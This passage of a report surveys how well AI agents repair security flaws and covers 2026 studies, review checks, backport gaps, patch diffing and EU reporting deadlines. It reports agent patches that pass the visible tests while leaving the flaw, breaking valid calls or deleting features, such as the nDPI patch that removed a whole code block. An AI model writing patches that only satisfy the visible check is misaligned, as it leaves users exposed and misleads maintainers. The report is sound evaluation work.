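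Both patches prevent the crash and pass all of PHP's existing tests. But the AI's patch makes a valid call produce an error, which breaks any program that relies on that call. The developers' new test catches this because it runs the same call and compares the result with the ten expected numbers.

Other fixes leave the danger in place. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. One part of mruby packed a function's arguments wrongly, and another part crashed when it read them. An agent added a check where the crash occurred, but a similar operation that read the wrongly packed arguments elsewhere could still crash.

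### How often accepted patches are wrong

Four studies from 2026 took patches that had passed the usual checks and tested them further.

Zhang, Park and colleagues tested two simple agents, both running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now an old model. They gave the agents the competition's planted flaws and inputs that triggered them. Two people then reviewed every patch that built, stopped the attack and passed the project's tests. Yu and colleagues tested three repair systems on 209 flaws in 20 projects, using the tests that the projects' developers had written alongside their own fixes.

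Shen and colleagues gave 11 agents 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. They generated many variations of each crashing input, and harmless inputs on which a patched program should behave normally. In *P2Patch*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) had one agent patch each of 101 known flaws and another attack the patched program.

| Study | What the patches had passed | What exposed the problem | Share with a problem |
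|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Park and colleagues | Original attack, project tests | Human review | 38% and 46% |
| Yu and colleagues | Original attack, project tests | Developers' new tests | over 40% |
| Shen and colleagues, best three agents | Original attack | Related attacks, harmless inputs, project tests | 39% to 42% |
| Iranmanesh and colleagues | Original attack | A second attack on the patched program | 41% of runs |

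The close agreement is partly a coincidence, because the studies used different flaws and different standards. Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause was far from the crash, which makes them harder than average. Yu and colleagues used the developers' tests, which can reject a sound patch that solves the problem in another way.

*PatchEval-Verified* (2026) tries to avoid that second problem with tests that accept any repair that removes the vulnerability. Its best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, repaired 84% of 230 real flaws in Go, JavaScript and Python. The same agent and model solved 59% of Shen and colleagues' tasks. Since the 230 flaws and their fixes are public, the model may have seen some of those fixes in training. On an older set of public flaws, Shen and colleagues found that a quarter of agents' patches were nearly identical to the developers' own, so they altered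 the code in their new benchmark to prevent this.

An agent will probably repair 60% to 85% of confirmed flaws correctly, with lower rates for harder flaws. Spending more on computing doesn't help much. Raising Codex's spending limit from $5 to $15 per flaw increased its success rate from 59% to 61.5%, and raising it to $25 brought no further improvement.

Shen and colleagues examined the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original crash but failed a later check. In 41 of them, the agent had added a narrow check near the crash, which other inputs could get around. Other failed patches changed the program's results or rejected valid input. One agent's patch for an overflow in the network tool nDPI deleted the whole block of code that extracted details of encrypted connections.

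Human fixes fail too. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) lists three incomplete repairs in popular Python projects. One of them left PyYAML, a library for reading settings files, open to an attack that runs the attacker's code. A team therefore needs to know how an AI's patches compare with those of its own developers, but none of the four studies measured both on the same flaws.

### Checks that catch a bad patch

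Plexus-utils, a Java library, unpacks archives into a chosen folder. A malicious archive could contain a file named `../escape.txt`, which the library would write outside that folder. In 2016 its developers added a check that the file's full path starts with the folder's path. This blocked the reported attack, but if the folder was `/tmp/x/target`, the check also accepted `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`, which is in a different folder. The developers fixed this more than nine years later by adding a slash to the end of the folder's path before comparing.

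Repeating the reported attack could not have revealed that gap. P2Patch, which uses this example, first requires an agent to produce a working attack. A second agent then writes a patch, and the first looks for a different attack on the same weakness. Each new attack that works becomes a test that later patches must pass. A separate program runs every attack, so neither agent judges its own success.

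This method raised the share of attacks blocked from 78% to 85%, measured on attacks that the agents had never seen and that the developers' official fixes block. About one in seven of those attacks still worked.

| Check | What it catches |
|---|---|
| Run the attack before and after the patch, and confirm that the program really ran | A failed build or broken test that looks like a blocked attack |
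| Write down the cause and the line where it starts | A check added only where the crash occurs |
| Try variations of the attack, and have someone else attack the patched program | A patch that fits one input |
| Run ordinary inputs and compare the results with the correct ones | Wrong answers, valid requests refused, deleted features |
| Run the existing tests and add one that states the correct result | Damage elsewhere, and a later return of the flaw |
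| Search for the same mistake in other files | A repair to one of several copies |

Comparing results is easy to leave out, because a crash is simpler to detect than a wrong answer. In the study by Shen and colleagues, 18 of Codex's patches failed only that comparison, and a manual review found that all 18 were bad. The researchers could compare each program Codex patched with a correctly patched version, but a team repairing a new flaw has no such version. It has to compare the patched program with the old one and decide which differences are intended.

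About 7% of the Codex patches that passed every check still left part of the cause in place, so a person should read each patch as well. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) puts the reading time at 16 minutes per patch. Two reviewers in the study by Zhang, Park and colleagues needed two person-weeks for 110 patches, or about 44 minutes per patch.

Another survey, *SoK* (2026), reports that agents have also been checking their own patches since late 2025. By October 2025, open-source projects had accepted 72 security fixes from Google's CodeMender, which checks whether each patch fixes the root cause and whether it has side effects before passing it on. This shows that an agent can produce fixes that maintainers want, but the count doesn't include any they rejected. The developers who tried DeepVulGuard found most of its fixes unusable, though that tool ran on a much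 older model.

### A thousand fixes a month

Microsoft has sped up its repairs, with monthly releases growing from about 100 fixes before June 2026 to 1,415 in October. November's release had 1,094 (Otto, 2026, *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday*). That brought the year's total to more than 5,100, and Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix the vulnerabilities (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*).

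Customers get these fixes in bundles. The more changes a bundle contains, the more likely it is that something breaks, and the harder it is to work out which change was responsible.

In the summer of 2026, the Linux Foundation surveyed 308 people who work on security in companies and open-source projects. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports that 83% were concerned about the extra maintenance that frequent updates bring, but only 44% felt prepared for it. When asked why fixes are delayed, 28% named the risk of breaking something and 22% a lack of time. Sixty percent said AI coding tools had increased the number of outside components in their code, which adds to the maintenance.

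Among teams with a dedicated security team or a role for AI threats, 43% fix most new alerts right away, compared with 23% of the others. Such teams are probably also larger and better funded, so adding a role may not by itself speed up fixes. The article's author runs ActiveState, which sponsored the survey and has a business interest in how companies manage components.

A team worried that an update will break something can limit the damage by installing it on a few machines first, watching them for a short time, and keeping a tested way to undo it. The team should decide in advance how long to watch, because waiting until everyone is sure can easily take months.

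### Fixes missing from released versions

A fix in the developers' code can also fail to reach the version people use. Most projects write new code in a main branch and maintain separate branches for released versions. Someone has to copy each security fix to the release branches, which is called backporting.

Roi Nisimi, a researcher at the security company Orca, searched for fixes that were in a project's main branch but not in its latest release. Nisimi told Bressers (2026) in the interview *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* that the results were "in the thousands" and included serious flaws in well-known projects. That is one person's count from an automated search, and some of the results may be harmless.

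The maintainers usually knew that they were fixing a vulnerability. The commit often named the security advisory, so Nisimi could find the gap easily, and an attacker could do so just as easily. Some projects had no automation for backports. Others had a label meant to trigger a backport, but nobody applied it or it didn't work. A small project can avoid most of this by requiring someone to tick off a list of supported versions before closing a security issue.

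AI can do much of the work of copying fixes to older versions of a program. *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (2026) tested tools on 45 cases where both the attack and the developers' test could be run. In 36 of them (80%), the best tool, PortGPT, produced a patch that blocked the attack and passed the test. The tools couldn't build the program or run the tests while they worked, so an agent that can do both might do better. A team still has to check each version separately, since a fix that works in version 3 may fail in version 1.

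### What a public fix reveals

An attacker who compares a program before and after a security fix can see which lines changed. If the shop publishes a version in which the order search passes the customer's name separately, the change shows where the old version is vulnerable and roughly what to type. This puts customers who update late at risk, and AI makes the comparison faster. Otto reports that Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports vulnerabilities, wrote on its blog that AI is "better at reversing patches" than at finding and exploiting flaws in closed-source software.

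PHP's emergency release on 21 October 2026 shows how little time there can be. It fixed two critical flaws, each rated 9.2 out of 10, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains one of them. If a request ran out of memory at the wrong moment, it could leave behind half-finished data that PHP would later use as if it were complete. A fix has to change what happens at that moment, and because PHP's code is public, anyone can read the change and learn where to attack.

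The PHP project had planned to publish the flaws and patches together, but word of the flaws leaked a day early (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). The project brought the release forward and published fixes for four supported versions on the same day, so users of the older supported versions were not left with a public flaw and no patch.

Secrecy had already partly failed. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the release, so the attacker can't have learned of them from the released patch. On release day, server operators had to work out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new package and how to tell whether it had been installed.

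A project should keep the time between making a fix visible and releasing it as short as possible. It can prepare and test the patch for every supported version in private, then publish everything at once. Delaying the release for further testing makes sense only while the flaw is secret. After a leak, releasing an imperfect patch or a workaround is usually better than waiting.

Dontje notes that the growing number of findings also makes it harder to keep the custom of giving a software maker 90 days before a researcher publishes a flaw. Makers with hundreds of reports need longer, but other people with the same AI models may find the same flaw sooner. A fixed deadline can't satisfy both concerns, so a serious flaw that a common model finds easily should get less time than a minor one.

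### Legal deadlines

Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report any vulnerability in their products that they know attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and makers must also inform affected users.

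This duty doesn't apply to a flaw that a scanner finds in unreleased code, or to a released flaw that nobody is known to have exploited. But it would normally cover the retailers' version of the shop software if that version is sold in the EU. The first deadline will often pass before a tested patch exists, so the team needs to decide beforehand who sends the warning and which workaround it can offer.

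### Ten repairs for forty findings

Suppose the shop's team receives 40 confirmed findings a month and can fix 10. If it fixes the 10 most urgent, the backlog grows by 30 a month and reaches 360 within a year. Better ranking changes which findings wait, but the backlog still grows at the same rate.

The team starts by looking for shared causes. Twelve findings are pages that glue a visitor's text into a query. Six are flaws in one outdated image library, and four are pages that don't check whether a record belongs to the customer asking for it. It then sorts the remaining 18 using the same questions as before about data, access and release dates. The numbers are invented:

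| Decision | Findings | Repairs used |
|---|---|---|
| Group: one safe query function for twelve pages | 12 | 2 |
| Group: update the image library | 6 | 1 |
| Group: one shared ownership check for four pages | 4 | 2 |
| Fix now, one at a time | 4 | 4 |
| Mitigate for now | 7 | 1 |
| Accept | 7 | 0 |

The ten fixes remove 26 flaws and reduce the danger from seven more. The team still has to test each of the twelve pages, because any of them may use the new function wrongly.

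The seven mitigated findings include an export page that the team has switched off and an upload form that now requires a staff login. All seven keep their places in the queue and carry over to the next month, and the team sets a deadline for replacing each workaround with a fix.

The team accepts the last seven because an attacker could gain very little from them. For each one, it records the reason, a review date, the change that would reopen it earlier, and a named owner with the authority to take the risk, such as the head of the product. For a crash in a staff-only report, the entry might read, "Accepted by the head of operations until 1 March; reopen if customers get access." Accepting a finding takes little work, but the reviews accumulate. At seven a month, the team would have 84 accepted findings after a year, and reviewing each one every three months would mean 28 reviews a month.

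An agent could draft patches for all forty findings. Reading them would take 11 to 29 hours at the review times above, and if four in ten were wrong, 16 would need more work. That may well be worth it, particularly for simple flaws with good tests, but the team should raise its limit of ten only after seeing how many drafts pass review.

If next month's forty findings all have different causes, grouping them won't help, and about thirty will need a workaround or an owner willing to accept the risk. When workarounds start to pass their replacement dates, the team has taken on more than it can repair. It then has to postpone features, remove code that few customers use, or hire someone.
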